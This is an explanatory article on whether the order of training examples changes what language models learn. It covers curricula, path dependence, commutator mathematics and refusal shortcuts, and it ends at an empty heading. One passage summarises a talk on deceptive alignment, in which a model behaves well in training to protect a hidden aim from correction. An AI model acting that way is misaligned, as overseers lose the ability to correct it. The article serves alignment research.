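# Does the order in which a model meets alignment examples shape what it learns?

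## What an order effect is, and the worry about easy cases coming first

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training changes the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, so the examples always come in some order. Some researchers suspect that this order affects what a model learns about good behaviour. They suspect that a model trained on plain cases first learns a crude rule, which the difficult cases that follow do not correct. Others expect the latest examples to have the most influence, or the order to make no lasting difference.

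### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so their training is unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that is first pretrained to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then training on long documents. The model learns to act as an assistant only after these stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example responses. In preference training, here by direct preference optimization (DPO), it then learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked better. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base stages took about 47 days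 and the later stages about nine.

Examples of when to help and when to refuse usually belong to that short last part, but the division isn't strict. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately put some instruction data into midtraining. A developer can also sort the examples within a stage, usually from easy to hard. This planned order is called a curriculum, an old idea that has had mixed results on ordinary tasks.

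In its simplest form, one update of the weights is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t. The gradient gₜ gives, for each weight, how fast the error on the current batch would rise if that weight grew, so subtracting it lowers the error. The learning rate ηₜ sets how far the weights move. Order can affect training because the gradient depends on the current weights. The same example meets a different model at step 10,000 than at step 10, and may move the weights in a different direction. If the model already gives the right answer with confidence, the error is close to zero and the example hardly changes the weights.

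The learning rate matters too. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, point out that the rate acts as a hidden weight on each example, since the same gradient moves the model less when the rate is small. The rate usually shrinks as training proceeds. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which takes a small OLMo 2 model through its later stages, the peak rate falls about 150-fold, from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in preference training and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning.

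### Alarming words and harmful requests

Refusal makes a good running example because anyone can check the cases. A developer wants the model to refuse requests that would do harm. That is the intended rule, the property the trainer wants the model to act on. Many harmful requests contain alarming words, so a model can also get most of its training cases right by refusing whenever such a word turns up. That is a shortcut: a surface cue that often gives the right answer and is not the rule anyone meant. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast blowing up a house with blowing up a balloon, and shooting someone with shooting a good photo. Adding two more requests gives the full set of combinations:

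| Request | Alarming word | Harm | Shortcut | Intended rule | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to blow up a house | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | easy |
| How to bake bread | no | no | help | help | easy |
| How to blow up a balloon | yes | no | refuse | help | hard |
| How to get a confused relative to sign a will unread | no | yes | help | refuse | hard |

An easy case here is one where the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer, so it gives no evidence for one over the other. In a hard case, the cue is missing or suggests the wrong answer. A hard case can be short and simple, as the balloon question is.

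Models do learn the shortcut. Kim and Kim trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 256 harmful requests built around five keywords. For each copy, they added a stock refusal to the start of the answer only when the request contained one chosen keyword; the other answers just explained what was wrong with the request. The copy trained with stock refusals for *shoot* then complied with 72% of harmless questions containing that word, against 88% for a copy trained only on explanations. That is a difference of eight questions out of 50. But compliance fell for each of the five keywords when it was the target, and mostly held up for the others, though it fell for *money* in every copy. Released models also respond to alarming words this way. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding an unrelated alarming word to a prompt raised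 refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points in all eight recent models they tested.

An order effect is a difference in the trained model that comes only from the sequence of the examples, with the examples and their number unchanged. Path dependence is the broader notion of how much the end state of training depends on the route taken, including accidents such as the random starting weights. Order effects are easy to find in a model's weights. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Commutator Memory* that if one copy of a model trains on source A and then source B, and another copy trains on the same material in the reverse order, the two end up with different weights, though the trace of the order fades with further training. For refusals, such a difference matters only if it changes how the model responds to the balloon question.

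### The worry in four claims

People who worry about easy cases coming first are usually making several claims at once:

1. Easy cases teach the shortcut. A model that has met only easy cases refuses on alarming words.
2. The model learns the shortcut before it learns the intended rule.
3. Later hard cases leave the shortcut in place. After many balloons and photographs, the word *shoot* still tips the model towards refusal. This persistence is entrenchment.
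4. Another order would have given a different rule. The same examples, shuffled or with the hard ones first, would have produced a model that responds to harm.

Each of these claims can be true even if others are false. The keyword experiment supports only the claim that easy cases teach the shortcut, because Kim and Kim never followed the harmful requests with a batch of hard ones.

Entrenchment alone does not show an order effect. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 easy cases and 50 hard ones. The shortcut may survive because there are so few hard cases, in which case it would also survive shuffling. Or the model may favour the cue. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it always sorts by colour. A bias that strong could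 preserve the shortcut whatever the order of the examples. Developers can also change what the training set contains. When Kim and Kim dropped the stock refusals from their main training set and kept the explanations, the model's compliance with one benchmark of harmless but alarming-looking questions rose from 39% to 71%.

The rival expectation is that later training overwrites earlier training. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. On this view, the hard cases should come last, so that no later training can undo them. Experiments on safety training offer some support. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a model that saw the same web text and the same safety text late in pretraining, but in opposite orders. Both branches then went through the same preference training, which eroded their refusals.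 The erosion on three sets of harmful requests averaged 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 when the safety text came last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 when it came first.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for harmless data that damages safety. Training on question-answering examples brought a Llama model's rate of harmful compliance to 10.4% when they came first in a series of tasks, and to 47.7% on average when they came last. Some of that gap may be due to safety damage from the earlier tasks.

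Overwriting is also an order effect, but it makes easy-to-hard training better than hard-to-easy. A finding that order matters therefore supports the worry only if easy-to-hard does worse. Neither of these two results shows whether the model learned the shortcut or the intended rule, since it could keep all its refusals while still basing them on particular words.

### High and low path dependence

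People disagreed about this in theory before most of the experiments were run. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger asked how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training and described two extremes.

With maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on which circuits (parts of the network that each do a particular job) form early. Early circuits vary from run to run and training never deletes them, so one can predict the finished model by inspecting it halfway through. Predicting which of two possible models will emerge requires following the order in which the network learns things, because a fixed measure such as simplicity is not enough. With minimum path dependence, similar runs reach the same result regardless of what the network learned first, and late training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better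 ones.

The post offers mechanisms for both. For high path dependence, a feature that already works can remove the error that would have driven the network to build a different one. A model that refuses on the word *shoot* gets the easy cases right, so those cases produce little error that would train it to represent harm. But a hard case brings the error back. When the model wrongly refuses the photographer, the gradient is large again. The shortcut survives only if the easiest fix to learn is narrow, such as an exception for photography. Hebbar and Hubinger allow for roughly this kind of fix when they imagine corrective training midway that builds only "shallow patches".

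Grokking is the standard example of a case where the path of training has little effect on the final model. A small network trains on arithmetic for a long time, does poorly on new problems, and then learns the exact algorithm. The post also sketches a case where a safe-looking feature stays stable through most of training until a late component destroys it.

High path dependence would make early checks informative and early interventions powerful, so a developer who got the first alignment examples right would gain a lasting benefit. But it would also mean that two laboratories with slightly different training recipes could end up with models that behave differently in important ways, and it would undermine any plan that relies on training to find, say, the simplest solution. Low path dependence would make results more consistent, but early examples would lose most of the influence they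 might have had.

Hubinger's talk explains why a goal formed early might matter more than a habit of refusing. It concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other aim behaves well in training to keep that aim from being changed. He starts with an agent trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Training it on enough hard cases, with the coin moved elsewhere, should correct the behaviour. But if path dependence is high, the result depends heavily on what the agent has already learned by then. If its aim has settled on the coin before it understands that it is in training, it gains nothing by pretending, and the aim is stable. If it understands this while its aim is still crude, it could pass every later test to protect that aim, and the hard cases would correct its behaviour without changing its goal.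 Hubinger thought the first sequence unlikely for any complicated task, since most of the early gains come from learning about the world.

He was less sure which extreme is closer to the truth, but leaned slightly towards low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of BERT, an early language model, that sometimes generalised in completely different ways after fine-tuning on identical data. He also cited reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail on the same set-up. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking and work suggesting that gradient descent finds particular solutions about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only the samples that fit the data.

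In the comments under the 2022 post, one reader was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training replicates so well. Another disagreed, citing a toy network 500 neurons wide. After about 100 steps of training with a penalty on the size of its weights, the network kept the boundary it had learned between two classes for at least 5,000 more steps without the penalty. A network that never had the penalty learned a different boundary. The two readers largely agreed that nearly all random starts may lead to one outcome while a small deliberate push leads to another, but they differed over whether to call this path dependence. A curriculum is a deliberate push, so close agreement among shuffled runs is weak evidence about what a sorted run would do. Another reader guessed that path dependence is low for a model's overall error and moderate to high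 for specific behaviours, which would allow two models with equal scores to refuse for different reasons.

Robert Kirk's *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) focuses on fine-tuning. He called a process path independent if data order and starting weights make no real difference to the outcome. As a sign of path independence, he used a test of whether the error rises along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned models. If it doesn't, the two models tend to rely on similar mechanisms. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often fail the test, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, tend to pass. Kirk inferred that fine-tuning is path dependent when pretraining stops far from convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, and that this was true of the largest models of the day. He wrote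 the post in about two hours and said that experiments could test his inference. His reasoning also implies that small models with long pretraining should fine-tune more consistently. The smaller Olmo 3 model, pretrained on roughly 800 tokens per weight, would be a candidate.

### What a clean test holds fixed

A difference between models counts as an order effect only if they all see the same examples, each the same number of times, in different orders. For example, one model might get 1,000 easy refusal cases and then 1,000 hard ones, another might get the hard ones first, and a third might get them all shuffled. Comparing a model trained on easy cases and then hard ones with a model trained on the hard ones alone can't isolate an order effect, because the second model has seen half as many examples. If the first model did worse, we couldn't tell whether the easy cases hurt it because they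 came first or because they were included at all.

The learning rate is the easiest thing to get wrong when testing for order effects, because training usually takes bigger steps on early examples. Luo and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion weights on text sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate stayed constant, but the advantage shrank when the rate decayed in the usual way. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the better order can reverse. With total training and the amount of mathematical text both fixed, introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with web text, worked better with a falling learning rate, while saving it all for the end worked better with a constant one. An experiment that used only one of these schedules would have missed that the better order depends on the schedule.

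The same problem arises between stages. If the easy refusals come in supervised fine-tuning and the hard ones in preference training, the hard cases get a learning rate twelve times smaller at the OLMo 2 rates above. A shortcut that survives may be due only to that smaller learning rate.

The models also need the same total amount of training and have to be tested at the same point in it, because the trace that Sweeney measured fades as training goes on. A model tested right after its last easy case may show little more than a recency effect. Giving every model the same final stretch of mixed examples would help distinguish a temporary effect from a lasting one.

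The remaining possibility is chance. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on two different blends of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. Comparing one run from each blend gave the wrong winner 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at the highest, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Sweeney calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a real gap Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per side, where σ is the spread that shuffling alone produces. Detecting a gap as large as the spread therefore takes 16 runs per order, and detecting one half that size takes 63. That many runs is feasible when fine-tuning a small model but not when each pretraining run takes 47 days, so evidence about order over the whole of pretraining has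 to come mostly from smaller models or from very few runs.

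## Two training steps taken in either order

For two small training steps, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the difference that their order makes to the weights.

### The commutator

Take a model with weights θ and two batches of examples, A and B. Let g_A and g_B be their gradients at θ, and let η be the learning rate. A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. From the new position, the gradient of B is no longer g_B. It is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of B, a table of how fast each entry of B's gradient changes as each weight moves. The two orders therefore end at:

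A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

plus smaller terms of order η³. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two updates. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves the formula and puts a bound on the leftover terms. Because of the η², a learning rate ten times smaller makes the difference about a hundred times smaller, at least for plain gradient steps.

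We can check this with a model that has one weight w, starting at 0. Batch A has the loss ½(w − 1)² and pulls w towards 1, while batch B has the loss ½(w + 1)² and pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step on A takes w to 0.1. The gradient of B is then 1.1 instead of 1, so the step on B takes w to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The difference of −0.02 matches the formula exactly because the losses are quadratic. The weight ends slightly closer to the later batch's target because the first step moved it away from that target, which made the later batch's error larger.

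The advantage of coming last grows with the length of the blocks. Twenty steps on A followed by twenty on B end at about −0.77, while the same forty steps taken alternately end at −0.05.

### Easy and hard cases with two weights

The next example is an illustration simple enough to work by hand, not evidence about real models. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is w₁s + w₂c, where s stands for alarming wording (the shortcut) and c stands for harm (the intended rule). The target is 1 when the model should refuse, and the loss is half the squared distance from the target. Both weights start at zero.

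In the easy cases, s = 3 and c = 1, so the shortcut's input is three times as large as the rule's. Each weight moves in proportion to its input, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Training ends when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, at weights of (0.3, 0.1), where the shortcut supplies 0.9 of the output.

The model then trains on hard cases without the cue (s = 0, c = 1), like the request about the confused relative's will. w₁ gets no gradient because its input is zero, while the other weight rises to 1, so the weights end at (0.3, 1.0). The model now gets all of these hard cases right, but it scores only 0.1 on a conflict test with s = −3 and c = 1, a harmful request in unusually innocent wording. If the hard cases come first, the weights go to (0, 1). The easy cases then produce no error, so the weights stay there, and the model scores 1 on the conflict test.

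The result changes if the hard cases contradict the cue (s = −3, c = 1). Training on them after the easy cases moves the weights from (0.3, 0.1) to (−0.24, 0.28). This reverses the shortcut, so the easy cases now fail at −0.44. In the opposite order, the conflict cases fail by the same amount. Either way, the model gets only the most recent cases right and does not learn the rule.

Harmless requests with an alarming word, like the balloon question, have s = 3, c = 0 and a target of 0. If the model trains on them after the easy cases, it loses the shortcut, but the weights end at (0, 0.1) and it hardly refuses anything. If it trains on them first, it learns nothing from them, because an untrained model already gives 0. It then learns the full shortcut from the easy cases.

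| Hard cases | Easy first | Hard first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue missing | (0.3, 1.0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cue contradicted | (−0.24, 0.28) | (0.24, 0.28) | (0, 1) |
| Cue without harm | (0, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

So the kind of hard case matters as much as when it appears in the sequence. Hard cases that lack the cue don't change the shortcut, while those that involve the cue can remove or reverse the shortcut. Mixing easy and hard cases works for all three kinds of hard case because only the weights (0, 1) fit both.

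The commutator gives the correct direction of the order effect from the first step. For easy cases and cue-free hard cases, with both weights starting at zero, it is (3, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on each leaves the shortcut weight 0.03 higher when the easy step comes first, while the other weight is the same in either order. Training on each block to the end raises the gap to 0.3.

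The effect of order depends heavily on two features of the set-up. One is that training never replays earlier data. At (0.3, 1.0) the easy cases give 1.9, which is far too high, but the model doesn't see them again. One more round of easy cases followed by cue-free ones would cut the shortcut weight to 0.03 and raise the conflict test to 0.91.

The other is the squared loss, which penalizes an output of 1.9 as much as one of 0.1 when the target is 1. Language models usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the model gives the right answer more probability, so overshooting is not penalized. With such a loss, easy cases would never push the shortcut weight down, even when mixed with hard ones. They would also always leave a little error, so training on the hard cases first would not keep the shortcut weight at exactly zero.

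The lack of replay also matters in small networks. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained networks on pairs of image tasks in both orders, without replaying earlier data. How much a network forgot about task A correlated with the difference in performance on A between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction, since a network that learns A last ends close to its best performance on A.

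The size of the loss is more informative, because it depended on whether the two tasks shared outputs. On handwritten digits, a model that learned a second pair of digits lost an average of 1.3 points of accuracy on the first pair when each pair had its own outputs, and 35 points when both pairs used the same two outputs. As in the two-weight example, later training did the most damage where it had to reuse what earlier training had set.

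### Forecasting the better order

If the commutator describes how two orders differ, a developer might use it to choose between them without running both. Sweeney tested this by measuring how far the commutator points along the gradient of a third, target set of examples, then using the sign of that score to predict which order would give the lower loss on the target. In instruction fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 comparisons after one step on each source. For DPO, it was right in 98.9% of 356 comparisons.

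The forecast becomes less accurate as training goes on. After 20 steps per source, its accuracy was 73.1% for fine-tuning and 72.2% for DPO. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, using ordinary text, accuracy fell from 93.0% at one step to 65.3% at 50, where guessing would get 50%. Real fine-tuning often runs for much longer than 50 steps.

A cruder rule is to train last on the source whose gradient is more similar to the target's. On one set of Llama comparisons, this rule picked the better order 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the commutator. Much of the order effect at this scale therefore comes from recency, and some comes from curvature.

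These tests covered a narrow range of training setups. For the language models, Sweeney mostly trained two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1–2% of the weights, although accuracy was still 80.9% in a version that trained matrices in eight layers. The tests also used plain gradient steps. With AdamW, a standard optimizer for fine-tuning (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps), the same forecast was right between 46.7% and 57.1% of the time, close to guessing.

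Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested the formula more widely, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that train while the rest of the model stays fixed. On seven models, when the prediction and the actual steps used the same batches, the median ratio of measured to predicted difference was 1.002. The learning rate at which the two end points differed by a tenth of the distance travelled ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks, so there is no general step size below which order can be ignored.

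Their harder test, which they registered in advance, used three separate samples: one to compute the commutator, one to train on, and one to measure the effect. The test failed. The median cosine between the predicted and actual difference in weights was 0.043, compared with 0.9987 with shared data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The overall result was invalid under the registered rules because 73 of the 120 task pairings needed step sizes outside the allowed range, but the 0.043 comes from the pairings that stayed within range.

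Sweeney's forecasts were easier to make, because they only had to get the sign of a difference in loss right. There is also some evidence that the commutator reflects more than the particular examples in a batch. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney identified the 20 vocabulary tokens that the commutator affects most. Recomputing it on separate batches gave at least 82% of the same tokens, compared with 35–49% for random directions. The sources seem to interact in a repeatable way, but nobody has shown that this is enough to plan a long training run.

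### Optimizer memory and shuffle noise

The η² in the formula applies when each step uses only the current gradient. AdamW and other optimizers with momentum step along a running average of recent gradients. Sweeney showed that this makes the effect of order proportional to η instead of η², which is much larger when η is small.

In a common setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. Over a window of 16 steps, the first gradient contributes to every step, with a total weight of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 0.815. The last gradient contributes to only one step, with a weight of 0.100. Swapping two examples therefore changes the result even if the loss has no curvature. Most of the last gradient's effect would come in later steps, and that part is lost if training stops at the end of the window.

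Experiments on Pythia-1B, another small open model, fit this account. Sweeney found that the gap between two orders grew in proportion to the learning rate raised to the power 1.988 with plain gradient steps and 0.998 with momentum. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the effect of order to about a quarter without momentum, but only to about half with it.

This helps explain why a single run so often gave the wrong ranking of the two blends of mathematics and code. At the lowest learning rate, the true gap in loss between the blends was 0.0016, and the spread from shuffling alone was 0.0011. At a rate four times higher, the spread rose almost fourfold to 0.0042, while the gap was 0.0013 and favoured the other blend.

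Noise of this kind tends to average out. Sweeney calculates that if training reshuffles the data in every window, the effects add up like a random walk, growing with the square root of the number of windows. If the same source comes first every time, they can grow in proportion to that number. In a curriculum with long blocks, this part of the optimizer's memory matters mainly at the changeover between blocks and at the end, because with the 90% setting a gradient delivers more than 98% of its push within 40 steps. A shortcut that persisted for thousands of steps would need another explanation.

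Order can still leave a precise trace in the weights. Sweeney compared pairs of models that had taken one plain gradient step on each of two sources, in opposite orders, and could tell which source each model was trained on first in 92% of cases across four language models. This required knowing both candidate sources.

### Information carried by order alone

So far, order has made a small difference to models that all learn roughly the same thing. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, reports a case where it decides whether a network learns the task at all. A small transformer had to add two numbers modulo 9,973, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 9,973. The training set held 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all those possible. LeDoux kept the pairs, the starting weights and the training settings the same and compared four orders:

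| Order of the pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same order every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
| A fresh shuffle every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, same order every pass | 0.01% (chance) | 5,000 |

The network trained on freshly shuffled pairs memorised them without finding the general method. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer could not even memorise them. Consecutive batches of sorted pairs covered different answers, and LeDoux argues that they kept pushing the network in contradictory directions.

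The successful networks solved the problem with waves of particular frequencies. In the network trained on the order based on 99, the strongest frequency by the third pass was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. No single pair gives any clue to the number 99, so the network can only have learned it from the sequence. The same frequency was strongest with six different random seeds, each of which also drew a different set of training pairs.

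LeDoux explains this with the same product of one batch's Hessian and another's gradient that appears in the commutator. These contributions accumulate when the order repeats, but under fresh shuffling they point in a new direction on each pass and largely cancel. To measure them, LeDoux ran three shuffled passes from the same weights, treated their average gradient as the part due to content, and counted the rest as due to order. The order part made up 83–89% of the gradient's size in all four conditions, including fresh shuffling. That figure includes noise, as LeDoux points out, so a large share does not mean that the network is learning anything from the order.

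If this carried over to language models, checking training examples one by one would miss part of what a model learns from them. But that is a big extrapolation, because the useful orders repeated for hundreds of passes, while large-scale pretraining makes few passes over most of its text. Modular addition also benefits from ordering unusually easily, since almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some periodic pattern that helps with the task. None of the four orders ran from easy to hard.

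The evidence is also limited. LeDoux ran the fresh-shuffle condition with only one seed, and one of the six runs using the order based on 99 stalled at 20–25% accuracy. The effect shrinks when data is plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and 26.5% of all pairs in the training set, the freshly shuffled network also learned the general method, and the networks trained in fixed orders learned it only about 20% faster.

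## Training from easy to hard on ordinary tasks

Researchers were comparing easy-to-hard training with other orders long before anyone applied the idea to alignment. Most of this work concerns tasks such as recognising images or predicting text. In the larger tests, order usually made little difference to final accuracy, though it could change how fast a network learned.

### Scoring and pacing

The modern literature begins with *Curriculum Learning* by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009). They hypothesised that starting with easy examples makes training converge faster and, when the loss has many local minima, leads the network to a better one. The second effect would be a beneficial form of path dependence, because the early examples would steer the network towards a good solution.

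In their shape-recognition experiment, networks had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Some networks first spent up to 128 passes on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less, and then switched to the full range of shapes. These networks did better than those that trained on the full range throughout, but they had also seen a larger variety of images. The team therefore added two controls, one that mixed both sets of shapes from the start and one that used only the easy shapes. Both did worse than the networks that went from easy to hard. In another experiment, on a simple linear classifier, the team counted an example as harder if it had more irrelevant inputs. Both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders beat the usual random order.

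Ten years later, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into a scoring function, which ranks the examples by difficulty, and a pacing function, which sets how quickly the harder ones join the training set. In their main experiment, a network learned to distinguish five kinds of small mammal from 3,000 images, ranked by the confidence of a classifier built on a larger network. Over 50 repetitions, the easy-first networks learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. Ranking the images randomly, with the same pacing, did no better than ordinary training. Most of the benefit came early in training. A brief period on the easiest images, followed by training on all of them, worked about as well as a gradual curriculum.

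Ranking images by the loss of a fully trained network helped, but ranking them by the loss of the network still in training lowered that network's accuracy.

Hacohen and Weinshall also found that drawing every batch from a small set of easy examples raises the effective learning rate early in training, which can skew comparisons of this kind. They therefore tuned the rate separately for each condition. Weinshall's group had not done this in an earlier experiment, and Hacohen and Weinshall warn that the gains in that experiment may have come from a badly chosen rate.

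They were less clear about whether a curriculum changes the solution a network reaches. They proved that, under certain assumptions, favouring easy examples makes the best solution stand out more without changing which solution is best. But when they measured gradients, the average for the easiest images was far from the average for the whole training set. They took this as a sign that easy examples steer the network towards different local minima.

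### The test with 25,000 models

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran a much larger test in *When Do Curricula Work?*, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. They scored each image by how reliably networks trained without it classified it correctly. They combined 180 pacing functions, which set how fast the training set grows, with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. The random order added images regardless of difficulty, to separate the effect of a growing training set from the effect of ordering by difficulty.

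Many of these combinations beat the average of 540 ordinary training runs. But the best result from 180 schedules will be partly luck. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. None of the three orders beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Random order produced the highest average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100.

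The orders did change how the networks learned. Networks trained from hard to easy learned the difficult images sooner, but their final accuracy was about the same. This looks like low path dependence, at least for accuracy.

Easy-first training hardly changed the order in which the networks learned the images, because ordinary training already follows a similar order. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, similar networks learned the images in a similar order. So shuffling the examples does not stop a network from learning the easy ones first. If the same is true of refusals, a model could learn to react to alarming words before it learns about harm, even without a curriculum.

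Wu and colleagues found two conditions in which easy-first training did help. The first was very short training. Easy-first training made no difference with 17,600 steps, but it improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 1,760 or 352 steps, and the gain was larger at 352. At 352 steps the random curriculum also beat ordinary training, so some of the benefit came from starting with a small training set. The learning rate fell to zero over each run, so it also fell faster in the short runs.

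The second condition was wrong labels. When the team scrambled 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, easy-first training won by a large margin. At 20% and 60%, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images, so the gain came from selecting data and had little to do with the order. In tests on larger sets of food photographs, easy-first training again gave no gain under ordinary conditions but helped when training was short or labels were noisy.

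This second result is a poor guide to alignment data. In a noisy dataset, difficult examples are often mislabeled, so leaving them out helps. But the question about blowing up a balloon is labeled correctly, and only examples like it teach the model not to refuse just because a request contains alarming words. A curriculum that dropped the most difficult examples could remove these correctly labeled ones.

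The design also doesn't test order alone, because it shows some images more often than others. If a schedule uses only the easiest 20% of images for the first 80% of training and all images after that, each easy image appears about 21 times as often as each of the others. If easy-first had clearly won, the extra repetition could have been the reason.

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) also finds that, in a simplified model trained on fresh examples throughout, curricula speed up learning but have minimal effect on final performance. The benefit depends on having a small relevant signal hidden among many irrelevant variations. In some settings, both easy-first and hard-first training help, which may explain why earlier researchers recommended opposite orders.

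### Curricula for language models

Large language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so the text can be reordered without repeating any of it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested four orders on models of 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained each size on 300 billion tokens, cut into the same fixed samples. One order was random, and the others sorted the samples by the average age at which people learn their words, by word frequency, or by the variety of their verbs. They also trained two models with 1 billion weights, one in random order and one sorted by verb variety.

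The models went through the same broad phases of training under all four orders, but the time they spent in each phase differed. Sorting the examples helped most clearly late in training, in the smaller models. With random order, the loss of these models eventually began to rise again, and their output layer showed signs of running out of capacity. Models trained with the sorted orders largely avoided this. The gap between sorted and random order had mostly gone at 410 million weights and was also small at 1 billion.

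Order had larger effects on particular skills. On one test of grammar in questions, the 31-million-weight model scored 74.2% after training sorted by verb variety and 55.5% after random order. The 410-million-weight model scored 82.2% and 83.7%, respectively. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average across model sizes, though the effect varied widely between sizes. An average score over many tasks can therefore hide an order effect on one of them, although most of these comparisons rest on single runs.

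When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for the 31-million-weight model, accuracy was lower through most of training and the late advantage disappeared. But they point out that sorting text by these scores also sorts it by source. The word-frequency order put computer code early and general web text late, so the effect may come from the sequence of topics rather than difficulty.

An earlier test gives less reason to think that direction matters. *QuRating* (2024) trained models on 30 billion tokens sorted by how much expertise each text required. Compared with random order, performance on a set of tasks rose by 0.6% with the least demanding text first and by 0.5% with the most demanding first. Only starting with the least demanding text also improved the prediction of new text.

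Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison for fine-tuning in *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. Their difficulty score combines a model's loss on an example with an estimate of how familiar its words are from pretraining. The models train on the data twice, first from easy to hard and then in shuffled order. Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4% on mathematics and coding tests across four models.

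The table gives the average score after two shuffled passes, then the change in points under other orders. The second pass was shuffled in every column except the last.

| Model | Shuffled | Easy first | Hard first | Easy and hard evenly mixed | Easy first in both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | +1.7 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −8.0 |
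| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | +4.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 62.7 | +1.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −6.5 |

Easy-first order did best for all four models, which is some evidence of a real effect. The evenly mixed order should score about the same as ordinary shuffling, but its scores differed by up to a point, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Gains of 1.6 or 1.7 points are not far above that, though Gemma's gain of 4.3 points is harder to dismiss as noise.

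In the last column, two models lost 6.5 and 8.0 points when both passes ran from easy to hard. Hu and colleagues suspect overfitting to part of the data. Recency could also explain the losses, because these models finished on a long run of the hardest examples, while the others finished on a mixture. Shuffling the second pass avoided the losses, so the same curriculum can appear helpful or harmful depending on what follows it.

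### How a falling learning rate weakens late examples

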